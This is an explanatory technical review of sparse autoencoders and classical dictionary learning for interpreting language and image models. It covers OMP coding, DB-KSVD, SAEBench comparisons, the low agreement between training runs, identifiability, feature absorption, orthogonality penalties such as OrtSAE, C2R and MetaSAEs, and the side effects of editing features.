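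*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* kept an SAE's trained dictionary and replaced only the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). The SAE had 4,096 atoms and was tested on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. With the same number of active atoms, OMP reduced the relative error from 0.343 to 0.270. It was also far slower, coding 207 tokens per second on a GPU, compared with over two million for the encoder.

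A lower error does not always improve the language model's predictions. In two larger models, OMP hardly changed the predictions when used with an ordinary dictionary that had fewer atoms than dimensions. The gain was larger for dictionaries with 16,384 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, but each atom in these was restricted to at most 102 non-zero entries. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having more atoms from the effect of this restriction.

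### Scaling K-SVD to language models

If better coding helps, a classical algorithm might also learn better atoms. Until recently this was hard to test because K-SVD implementations had handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of signals. Valentin and colleagues developed DB-KSVD (Double-Batch K-SVD) for much larger data.

The precomputed Gram matrix described earlier speeds up the coding step, but the atom updates were harder to accelerate. K-SVD updates atoms in sequence because each change affects the remainders that the next atom fits. DB-KSVD divides the atoms into random batches, with one atom per processor thread. All threads start from the same copy of the dictionary, update their atoms at the same time and then share the results. Two atoms in a batch may therefore correct the same error, so the method is not mathematically equivalent to K-SVD, but Valentin and colleagues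 found that this did not slow convergence much.

Each update also requires finding the direction that best fits the remainders. This is the leading eigenvector of EEᵀ, where E is the matrix whose columns are the remainders. For Gemma-2-2B, EEᵀ is 2,304 × 2,304 regardless of how many signals use the atom, and an iterative solver can find its leading eigenvector without computing the others.

DB-KSVD also batches the signals. Each round uses 65,536 new signals instead of all the data, so forty rounds used about 2.6 million activations, which came from the 12th layer of Gemma-2-2B. Valentin and colleagues learned dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms, with k set to 20, 40 or 80.

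With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, a full run of DB-KSVD took about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 threads. A standard implementation of K-SVD would take an estimated 30 days or more, based on its speed on a smaller problem. This was the fastest setting for DB-KSVD. With k = 80, one round took 338 seconds instead of 5.5, so 40 rounds would take nearly four hours. With 16,384 atoms and k = 80, a round took only 42 seconds, because each atom then appears in fewer signals. The comparison is with older K-SVD code, so it does not show whether DB-KSVD is faster than training an SAE.

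### Benchmark results

Valentin and colleagues compared the dictionaries on six measures from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs on language models.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when rebuilt activations replace the originals |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe an atom well enough to predict where it is active |
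| Absorption | Whether a general atom fails to fire where a more specific one does |
| Sparse probing | How well a few atoms can classify text, for example by language |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether setting a few atoms to zero removes a misleading cue from a classifier |
| Attribute-value entanglement | Whether one can change one property of a thing without changing others |

With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on every measure except automated interpretability and one of the sparse probing tests. It was also competitive with newer SAEs, again except on automated interpretability. Results with 16,384 atoms and on the smaller model Pythia-160M were similar for most measures.

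Valentin and colleagues suggest that high coherence explains the weaker interpretability scores. They measured coherence by computing each atom's largest inner product with any other atom. In the dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD's values were relatively high, especially at low k, and a noticeable number of atoms were nearly identical to another atom.

To reduce the overlap, they borrowed a method from Matryoshka SAEs, which learn atoms in groups of increasing size. The first 256 atoms fit the signals as well as they can, the next group fits what is left, and so on. Each group may use an equal share of the k coefficients. Grouping the atoms lowered coherence and improved automated interpretability, but slightly worsened loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. With 16,384 atoms, DB-KSVD's coherence was already relatively low without grouping, and grouping didn't improve interpretability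 much.

This pattern fits the coherence explanation, but the groups also change what the atoms represent. The signs of the coefficients are another possible cause. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients are negative in the image experiments below. An atom used with both signs can represent two opposite patterns, and a single description may not cover both.

Valentin and colleagues repeated the comparison on DINOv2, a family of image models, using one activation vector for each of about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. All dictionaries had 4,096 atoms. The table gives the results for k = 32, with sparse probing limited to one atom per class.

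| Measure | Small model, SAE | Small model, DB-KSVD | Larger model, SAE | Larger model, DB-KSVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.812 | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| Sparse probing | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.723 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD reconstructed the activations better than the SAE, but single SAE atoms matched image classes better. With five atoms per class, the probing gap in the larger model shrank, with DB-KSVD scoring 0.969 and the SAE 0.972, so DB-KSVD's atoms seem to carry the same information spread over more atoms. Both methods used matching pursuit to compute the codes in this test, so it compares the dictionaries fairly but does not evaluate the SAE's encoder.

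### Are both methods near the limit?

Valentin and colleagues suggest that similar scores from two such different algorithms may mean that both are close to the theoretical limit. This is a reasonable first guess, since a shared limit would explain the similarity.

Other results contradict this for reconstruction. OMP reduced the reconstruction error of a trained SAE's dictionary by a fifth without changing any atoms. In the DINOv2 experiment on the smaller model, DB-KSVD explained 94% of the variance at k = 64 and the SAE explained 87%, so at least this SAE reconstructed the data much less accurately than is possible with 4,096 atoms.

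Sparse autoencoders and classical dictionary algorithms may share a limit for interpretability, because both describe an activation as a sum of a few atoms and choose the atoms to reduce squared error. If a network stores some information in another form, such as a curve or a combination that only a nonlinear function can read, both methods would miss it in similar ways. Their agreement would then reflect the limit of sparse sums, and one might still learn more about the network with a different kind of method.

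The benchmark could also be too weak to separate good dictionaries from bad ones. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so the SAEs' scores on those tasks could be higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the measures as proxies, and excludes absorption from its audit because that measure diagnoses one failure rather than general quality.

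Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) give more direct evidence of this weakness in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M. Reconstruction errors ranged from 0.148 to 0.179, and separate training runs agreed much more for some kinds than for others. Yet all four kinds scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing. Equal sparse probing scores are therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good, or even similar.

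### Agreement between training runs

If the data determined the dictionary, two runs of the same method should find the same atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with TopK SAEs on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 atoms and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

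They paired the atoms of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoder filters and once using the decoder atoms. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of atoms were shared, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 131,000 atoms. The criterion is fairly lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

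About 35% of the atoms in one SAE had no match in any of eight others. If every atom had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. The SAEs therefore seem to find one set of atoms reliably, along with many others that rarely recur.

Unmatched atoms were harder to describe on average than shared ones, but some had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss patterns that another one finds.

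Agreement fell with more atoms and with a higher k, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Why several dictionaries can fit the same data

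Some of the disagreement arises because different dictionaries can rebuild the data equally well. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies very sparse data, in which usually only one true feature is active at a time. The error is then close to zero if the SAE rebuilds each feature correctly when it occurs alone, which can happen without any atom matching a feature.

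For example, let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the SAE have the atoms (0.707, 0.707), (0.707, −0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), which it also uses as filters. The first two atoms rebuild (1, 0) exactly and the first and third rebuild (0, 1) exactly, each with coefficients of 0.707. A TopK SAE with k = 2 therefore has zero error, although neither true feature is among its atoms. An L1 penalty would favour the true features because their coefficients sum to 1 instead of 1.41. TopK with k = 1 would also favour them. When k is too high, different dictionaries can fit the data equally well, which may be one reason agreement between runs falls as k rises.

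Training can also get stuck at a poor solution. In a small example from Tang and colleagues, one atom, (0.5, 0.5), responds with a coefficient of 1 to both features, and a second atom is dead. Changing only the first atom or only its encoder would not reduce the error, but using the second atom would. They call such points spurious partial minima and prove that they are common. This explains why resetting dead atoms helps. In an SAE with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B, resetting them lowered the final error.

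Tang and colleagues tested recovery directly on artificial data made from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. They counted a feature as recovered only if the cosine was above 0.95. TopK SAEs recovered 85% of the features, and ReLU SAEs recovered none. With some atoms fixed to known features, TopK SAEs recovered 88% of the remaining features.

Two details weaken these results. The test compares the features with the encoder's filters, which may not match the dictionary's atoms when those atoms overlap. The zero for ReLU may therefore understate what its dictionary learned. The data also fall outside the theory, whose approximation requires each feature to be active on at most one input in 1,000. In the test, each was active on about one in 100.

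The best solution can also depend more on the method than on the network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the atoms of an optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. With unlimited atoms, one of the best solutions gives every data point its own atom. For example, the signal (1, 1) needs coefficients that sum to 2 with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 1.41 with a single unit-length atom in its own direction. A larger dictionary is therefore not necessarily closer to the true features.

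Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 3,700 atoms on web text like its training data or on English Wikipedia. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code, and on activations from other layers. The SAE's atoms appear close to optimal for its training data, but not for these other data. A different training set could lead to a different dictionary for the same network.

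### Making sparse autoencoders identifiable

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. This is a weaker condition than finding the true features, but researchers can measure it without knowing those features.

Two SAEs with identical atoms can still return different codes for the same input. In the pentagon from the section on classical methods, for example, atoms 1 and 3 together produce the same signal as 0.618 times atom 2, so one encoder could use the pair and another the single atom. The restricted isometry property rules this out but is impractical to check in full, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets formed by combining the active atoms of two inputs in the data. They prove that two SAEs meeting this condition have nearly the same atoms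 and codes if their errors are small and the atoms occur in enough different combinations.

Their identifiable SAE changes the standard TopK design in three ways:

- The code may contain negative coefficients, so the dictionary no longer needs pairs of opposite atoms. The encoder keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, a method called AbsTopK.
- A penalty discourages overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together.
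- In one version, the encoder runs for five rounds, much like the learned solver LISTA, instead of one.

Nelson and colleagues tested the changes one after another, with 4,096 atoms, 768 dimensions and k = 40. The artificial data came from random atoms. Code agreement is the number of atoms both runs use for an input, divided by the number at least one run uses.

| SAE | Artificial: error | Artificial: code agreement | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: code agreement | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: code agreement |
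|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| With the overlap penalty too | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| With five rounds too | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

On artificial data, the full method recovered almost identical codes in every run. Part of its advantage over a standard TopK SAE came from the test's design, because half of the true coefficients were negative and a standard TopK SAE cannot represent those without extra atoms. The five-round encoder made the largest difference, which confirms that a one-pass encoder can produce poor codes even with a good dictionary.

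On real activations, no version was best at everything. Allowing negative coefficients gave the best agreement on Pythia, raising the number of shared atoms from roughly 23 to 31 of the 40 in each code. Adding the overlap penalty then lowered agreement on Pythia but raised it on DINOv2. When OMP rather than the encoder computed the codes, the penalty raised agreement on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472, so it made the codes better determined, but the encoder did not benefit.

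The five-round encoder had the lowest error on both models, but also the lowest agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to training, which can reach different solutions, rather than to the encoder's design. On SAEBench, the five-round version preserved Pythia's predictions best, but it scored lower than the plain TopK SAE on spurious correlation removal (0.293 against 0.381).

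### Which classical assumptions hold in real models?

Classical theory already provides better coding algorithms, as well as measures of overlap that researchers can compute for any SAE. It also explains why a dictionary with near-duplicate atoms gives unreliable codes. But its guarantees depend on assumptions, some of which fail on real models and others of which nobody has tested.

The coherence guarantee does not apply to the DB-KSVD dictionaries with near-copies. For k = 20 it requires a coherence below 1/39, or about 0.026, and theirs is close to 1. No dictionary could satisfy the guarantee in Valentin and colleagues' runs with k = 40 and k = 80, because at Gemma's width and these dictionary sizes it covers at most 36 active atoms. The dictionaries in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* also failed the sufficient conditions derived for them. OMP still reconstructed the activations well, but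 this does not show that the codes were correct.

The restricted isometry results are more encouraging. Nelson and colleagues measured how far groups of 80 atoms on Pythia were from orthonormal, using the average squared deviation of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues from 1. The standard SAE scored 0.183 and the version with the overlap penalty scored 0.114. Random directions would score about 79/768, or 0.10, so the penalised atoms overlap little more than random ones on average. But the theorem depends on the worst group, which could be much further from orthonormal than the average.

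The theorem also requires a small error on almost every input. On Pythia, the error was still 15% to 18% of the activations' squared length, and it is unclear whether the missing part is noise, rare features or something that is not a sparse sum. Researchers also choose the number of active features, k, without knowing the true number, and the benchmarks do not show whether their choice is right.

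It is also unclear how much data is enough. DB-KSVD's error levelled off after about 1.3 million activations for both dictionary sizes, although the theoretical minimum number of activations described earlier is 16 times as high for the larger dictionary. More data had stopped improving the reconstruction by then, but the atoms could still be wrong.

The assumption about combinations is the least realistic for language. Nelson and colleagues' theorem requires, for every atom, pairs of inputs that have only that atom in common. If a model has one feature for dogs and another for Labradors, any two inputs that share the Labrador feature also share the dog feature, so the theorem does not cover this case. Dorrell's conditions also rule it out, since an optimal dictionary cannot contain an atom that is active only when another one is. Even if the network stored both concepts, an optimal SAE could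 not have a dog atom and a separate Labrador atom that is active only when the dog atom is.

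## Do more orthogonal features make a model easier to interpret and control?

Reducing the overlap between a sparse autoencoder's atoms makes some of its features more reliable, and in one experiment it made edits to a language model more precise. The evidence that it makes atoms easier to describe is much weaker. Researchers disagree about whether features should be orthogonal, because related concepts may overlap in the model.

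### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a model represents dogs by the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the dog is a Labrador. A Labrador then gives the activation (1, 1), and any other dog gives (1, 0). A dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes both correctly, but a Labrador needs both atoms, with coefficients that sum to 2.

Replacing the second atom with (0.707, 0.707) makes the code sparser. A Labrador now needs only this atom, with a coefficient of 1.41, and the code for other dogs stays the same. But the dog atom no longer fires on Labradors, so anyone using it to find dogs would miss the Labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific atom has absorbed part of the general one. The Labrador atom now contains the dog direction, so the inner product of the two atoms has risen from 0 to 0.707.

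Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, show that the usual sparsity rules reward absorption. If a share α of the dog direction moves into the Labrador atom, the L1 norm of a Labrador's code is

(1 − α) + √(1 + α²)

This falls steadily from 2 at α = 0 to 1.41 at α = 1, so even partial absorption lowers an L1 penalty. With TopK, the gain comes at α = 1, when one active atom is enough to represent a Labrador and the code has room for another. In language models, an atom for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a more specific atom fires instead. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chanin and colleagues that found absorption in hundreds of SAEs.

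In feature splitting, the general concept has no single atom. Suppose every dog in the data is either a Labrador, with activation (1, 1, 0), or a poodle, with activation (1, 0, 1). The atoms (0.707, 0.707, 0) and (0.707, 0, 0.707) give each dog a code with one active atom. The two atoms have an inner product of 0.5, and neither stands for dogs in general. Jin and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that splits into algebra, geometry and other topics. Each piece may be easy to describe, but a researcher looking for the general concept would not find it in the dictionary.

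Independent concepts can also merge, for example into one atom for red squares instead of separate atoms for "red" and "square". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such mixtures by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. Many atoms were combinations of simpler ones. An "Einstein" atom, for instance, broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can provide a unique and complete list of basic features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* presents a more optimistic view. In two models that turn text into vectors, larger SAEs recovered a growing set of stable features, including features at each level of a hierarchy.

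### What a penalty on overlap can fix

Absorption, splitting and merging all produce overlapping atoms, so penalizing overlap might prevent all three. The dog example shows when this works. The table gives the average L1 norm of a dog's code for three dictionaries, depending on how many of the dogs are Labradors.

| Dictionary | 10% Labradors | 50% Labradors | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0 |
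| Absorbed: (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.707 |
| Rotated: (0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, 0.707) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

Without a penalty on overlap, the absorbed dictionary has the lowest loss whether 10% or half of the dogs are Labradors. A strong enough penalty rules it out. The separate dictionary then has the lowest loss if 10% of the dogs are Labradors, but if half are, the rotated dictionary has a lower loss, even though one of its atoms fires only on dogs that are not Labradors. Orthogonality alone therefore does not identify the right atoms, just as it does not make a network's filters readable.

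### OrtSAE

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds an overlap penalty to BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active atoms over a batch. At each training step, the method divides the atoms at random into eight groups and compares only atoms in the same group, because comparing every pair of 65,536 atoms would take about two billion inner products. Within each group, it finds every atom's largest cosine with another atom, squares it and averages the results. Two near-copies land in the same group about once every eight steps. The penalty does not count opposite atoms, because it uses the largest cosine rather than the largest absolute value.

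The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, with an average of 70 active atoms per token. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% compared with BatchTopK. The table shows results for layer 20. The composition rate measures how well a small second SAE can rebuild the atoms. Spurious correlation removal is the SAEBench test from the previous section.

| SAE | Variance explained | Mean cosine with nearest atom | Absorption rate | Composition rate | Spurious correlation removal |
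|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.527 | 0.144 |
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 | 0.308 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.385 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 | 0.322 |

OrtSAE had less than half the absorption of BatchTopK and explained almost as much variance. In Llama-3-8B, absorption was 0.148 with BatchTopK and 0.070 with OrtSAE. OrtSAE also had a lower composition rate, but this is weaker evidence because atoms that point in very different directions are harder to rebuild from a few shared ones, whatever they represent.

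The Matryoshka SAE, which learns its atoms in nested groups, had more overlap than OrtSAE but only about a sixth of its absorption. Overlap is therefore not a reliable measure of absorption across methods. The groups reduce absorption in another way, by making the early atoms reconstruct the activations without help from later, more specific ones. But Matryoshka explained less variance and took about 50% more computation than a standard SAE.

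Korznikov and colleagues also compared the atoms of OrtSAE with those of BatchTopK. About 9% of OrtSAE's atoms had no counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's. An unmatched atom could be a new feature or an artefact of the penalty. In layer 12, the atoms of OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka were about equally easy for a language model to describe. The penalty made general atoms miss fewer of their cases, but it did not make the typical atom easier to describe.

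### Penalising activations or shared structure

Jin and colleagues argue that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, because absorption concerns when atoms fire and OrtSAE's penalty acts on their directions. Their own penalty, C2R, uses both the atoms' directions and their activations. For each atom, it finds the nearest other atom and adds the lengths of the two atoms' activation vectors over a batch.

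Suppose a batch contains ten dogs, one of them a Labrador. With separate atoms, the dog atom has an activation of 1 on all ten and the Labrador atom has an activation of 1 on one, so the lengths of the two activation vectors add up to √10 + 1 = 4.16. With absorption, they add up to √9 + √2 = 4.41. The sum of lengths is therefore lower for separate atoms, while the L1 norm is lower for absorption, at 10.41 compared with 11.

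If more than half the dogs were Labradors, the sum of lengths would also favour absorption, so the method relies on the general concept often occurring without the specific one. Jin and colleagues tested a formal version of this condition on 4,555 pairs of atoms with absorption, and 88.1% met it. C2R also multiplies each sum by the squared cosine between the two atoms, which removes the penalty for orthogonal pairs.

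In the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, C2R had less absorption and splitting than OrtSAE and preserved reconstruction. Matryoshka again had the least absorption but reconstructed less accurately. Description scores barely changed. When Jin and colleagues removed the cosine weighting, absorption fell sharply but reconstruction became much worse, because the penalty then acted on unrelated atoms too. They warn that even the full method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

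Measuring pairwise overlap can also miss redundancy shared among several atoms. If a₁ to a₄ are orthogonal atoms of length 1, the atom (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/2 overlaps with each by only 0.5, yet the four together rebuild it exactly. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) penalises such redundancy directly. A second SAE with 1,800 atoms learns to rebuild the 20,480 atoms of the main SAE, and the main SAE is penalised for every atom that is easy to rebuild. Training alternates between the two.

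On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different atoms by 7.5% and raised the description score from 0.230 to 0.248. This is the main evidence that reducing redundancy can improve descriptions, but the effect is small, and only 51.6% of matched atoms improved. Reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%.

Levinson's method split an atom that covered both meanings of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too". The original atom had a description score of 0.727, and the new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174. Separating two meanings can be right even if the new atoms are harder to describe. With the strongest penalty, correlations between atoms rose by 2.6% to 3.8% instead of falling, and the error grew by up to 19.6%. Levinson attributes this to too strong a penalty separating directions that share real structure.

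### Side effects of changing one feature

Orthogonal features are also desirable for control. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derive a link between feature overlap and the side effects of an intervention. They assume that an activation is a sum of features, y = Dx, and that the model reads the features back with inner products, Dᵀy = DᵀDx.

Increasing feature j by δ adds δdⱼ to the activation, which also changes the reading of every other feature i by δ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩. The squares of these unwanted changes add up to δ² times the sum of the squared overlaps between dⱼ and the other atoms. Averaged over all n choices of j, this total is δ²(n − 1)M, where M is the average squared overlap between two different atoms.

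The features that are already active interfere with each other in the same way. If k random features are active, with independent coefficients of mean zero and variance σ², the average squared error in the model's output probabilities is at most

½‖A‖²(n − 1)M(kσ² + δ²)

where A is the matrix that turns features into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the most it can stretch a vector. Halving the average squared overlap therefore halves the bound. In a small simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, dictionaries with less overlap did have smaller errors, although the bound was far from tight.

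However, the bound cannot be small for an overcomplete dictionary. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, (n − 1)M is at least 27.4, by the argument behind the Welch bound. Even in the best case, the unwanted changes have a typical combined length of 5.2δ, more than five times the intended change. They average only about 0.02δ per feature, and the nonlinear steps in a real model may remove many changes of that size. The 0.7δ change caused by a single overlap of 0.7 is much harder to remove. Random directions already come within 4% of the lowest possible M, so a penalty is likely to help mainly by removing unusually large overlaps.

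### Swapping names in Gemma-2-2B

Miller and colleagues tested whether less overlap makes interventions more precise. They took an existing TopK SAE with 65,536 atoms and trained it further on mathematical word problems, adding λ times the sum of squared overlaps to the reconstruction error. They set the penalty strength λ to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. To save computation, they compared only 1,024 randomly chosen atoms at each step.

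They then inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma-2-2B, so that later layers received only its reconstruction, built from 20 active atoms. Finally, they froze the dictionary and fine-tuned the language model and the encoder. A stronger penalty reduced overlap without significantly changing accuracy on a standard set of word problems.

For the intervention, they found 12 features that stood for men's names and chose 30 problems about men. Whenever the feature for the original name fired, they switched it off and switched on the feature for another name. Testing 12 original names with 11 replacements for each on 30 problems gave 3,960 tests. A precise edit should change the name without affecting the reasoning.

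With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared, whatever the penalty, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The table also shows shared text, which is the proportion of the original answer that remains, in the same order, in the edited answer, and feature shift, which measures how much the mix of active features changes. Lower feature shift is better.

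| Penalty | Shared text | Feature shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than none on both measures, but the two weaker ones did worse than none. This suggests that less overlap does not always mean fewer side effects. Results for other concepts were also uneven. With animals, the new word appeared in 93.4% of answers with the strongest penalty and 90.6% without one. In a repeat on the smaller model Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties again helped new names to appear.

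The improvement may also come from having fewer features to disturb, since the SAE used about two thirds as many atoms with the strongest penalty as it did without one. The name test is also fairly easy, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the name, as Miller and colleagues point out. Changing a number or a unit would test more directly whether an edit leaves the rest of the reasoning intact.

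Because Gemma-2-2B was fine-tuned, the experiment shows only that a model can adapt to a more orthogonal dictionary and still solve the problems. The original model's features may not have been nearly orthogonal, and the same edits may not work on it. The features also did not become easier to describe. Given a feature's description, another language model picked the right passage out of five 37% to 47% of the time, with no significant difference between penalties.

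### When related concepts really overlap

A penalty on all overlaps between atoms assumes that distinct concepts have orthogonal directions. Suppose instead that a model represents Labradors and poodles by directions 60 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.5. In the closest symmetrical pair of orthogonal atoms, each atom lies 15 degrees outside its breed's direction. A Labrador then has a coefficient of 0.97 on its own atom and 0.26 on the poodle atom, and a poodle has the reverse. Making the atoms orthogonal has therefore mixed two concepts that were separate.

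*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a weaker condition, conditional orthogonality. It sorts concepts into levels of a hierarchy and requires orthogonality only between atoms at different levels:

⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ = 0 whenever i and j are at different levels

For example, dogs could have the direction (1, 0, 0), while the directions that distinguish Labradors and poodles are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Both breed directions are orthogonal to the dog direction, but their dot product with each other is 0.6. The idea follows work by Park and colleagues, who found that language models tend to represent parent and child concepts in orthogonal subspaces.

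Under both conditional orthogonality and OrtSAE, a dog atom and a Labrador atom should not overlap, so absorption counts as an error. The two approaches differ on whether related concepts at the same level, such as two breeds, should overlap.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* also describes MP-SAE, an autoencoder whose encoder runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps. If a step picks the atom d for the residual r, the new residual is orthogonal to d:

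⟨d, r − ⟨d, r⟩d⟩ = ⟨d, r⟩ − ⟨d, r⟩ = 0

This makes the encoder less likely to choose a similar atom next. If another atom has an inner product of 0.9 with d, its inner product with the new residual is at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 times the residual's length. The encoder can therefore choose fairly distinct atoms from a dictionary that contains many similar ones.

The rule does not guarantee conditional orthogonality, because the next atom only has to match the residual and can still overlap with d. In the earlier matching pursuit example with the signal (4, 3), the first two atoms chosen overlapped by 0.6. The rule also does not prevent absorption. If the dictionary already contains the absorbed Labrador atom, matching pursuit picks it first and uses it to explain the whole activation.

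The first test used 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents into their children. Matryoshka kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative overlaps that the data did not contain. When siblings had low or moderate overlap, only MP-SAE recovered the structure both within and between levels. When the overlap was high, it recovered both less well. The artificial data met the condition that motivated MP-SAE, so the test shows that the method can find such a structure but not that real models have it.

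The second test used four image models, among them DINOv2 and CLIP, and dictionaries with 25 atoms per dimension. MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active atoms. Its full dictionary had higher cumulative coherence, but the atoms it used together on one input overlapped less. After training, running MP-SAE for more steps always reduced its error, whereas changing k could make TopK SAEs worse.

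CLIP represents images and captions in the same space. Standard SAEs mostly learned atoms that fired only on images or only on captions, while MP-SAE learned more that fired on both. An atom that responds to a picture of a dog and to the word "dog" is a better candidate for a concept than one that responds to the picture alone. These measures do not test whether people can describe the atoms or use them to steer a model. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents MP-SAE as a way to look for hierarchical features rather than a better SAE for every purpose.

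### Are ordinary dictionaries nearly orthogonal?

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary SAEs favour nearly orthogonal atoms. Miller and colleagues conclude that features do not become orthogonal without a penalty. The two claims are compatible because they are based on different comparisons.

Costa and colleagues found that four ordinary SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits learned dictionaries with less cumulative overlap than MP-SAE's. They attribute this to single-pass encoders making more errors when atoms overlap. Valentin and colleagues' results with DB-KSVD fit this explanation, since it codes signals step by step, as MP-SAE does, and learned more coherent atoms than SAEs did.

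Miller and colleagues compared an SAE trained without a penalty with others trained with one. Random directions are a useful reference point for both claims. With 65,536 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour would average about 0.09. In Korznikov and colleagues' layer-20 results, the average was 0.11 with their penalty, 0.35 for BatchTopK and 0.55 for ReLU. The atoms of ordinary SAEs therefore overlap less than those of step-by-step methods but far more than random atoms.

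### Angles depend on the inner product

So far, orthogonality has meant that the ordinary inner product is zero. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, argue that this inner product may be the wrong measure for a language model. The model turns its final activation h into scores Uᵀh for the next token. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h by Ah and U by (A⁻¹)ᵀU leaves every score unchanged but can change the angles between activations.

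The atoms a = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6. The matrix A with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) leaves a unchanged and turns c into (0, 1), which reduces the overlap to 0. We cannot tell from the final scores which of the two descriptions is right. There is less freedom to choose A in earlier layers of a real transformer, because a rescaling step there uses the ordinary length of the vector.

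Hu and colleagues therefore replace ⟨x, y⟩ with xᵀSy and choose S to make the atoms as close to orthogonal as possible. They estimate S as the inverse of the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 activations k, which amounts to whitening the activations without first subtracting their mean. The angles between activations for 128 unrelated names centred well away from 90 degrees with the ordinary inner product, but with the new one they centred on 90 degrees in every model tested.

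This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because whitening produces it for almost any data. Whitening makes the average of kkᵀ the identity matrix, so the average squared length of an activation is m, the number of dimensions, while the average inner product between two independent activations is at most 1. A typical cosine is therefore close to zero whether or not the new inner product reveals how the model represents concepts.

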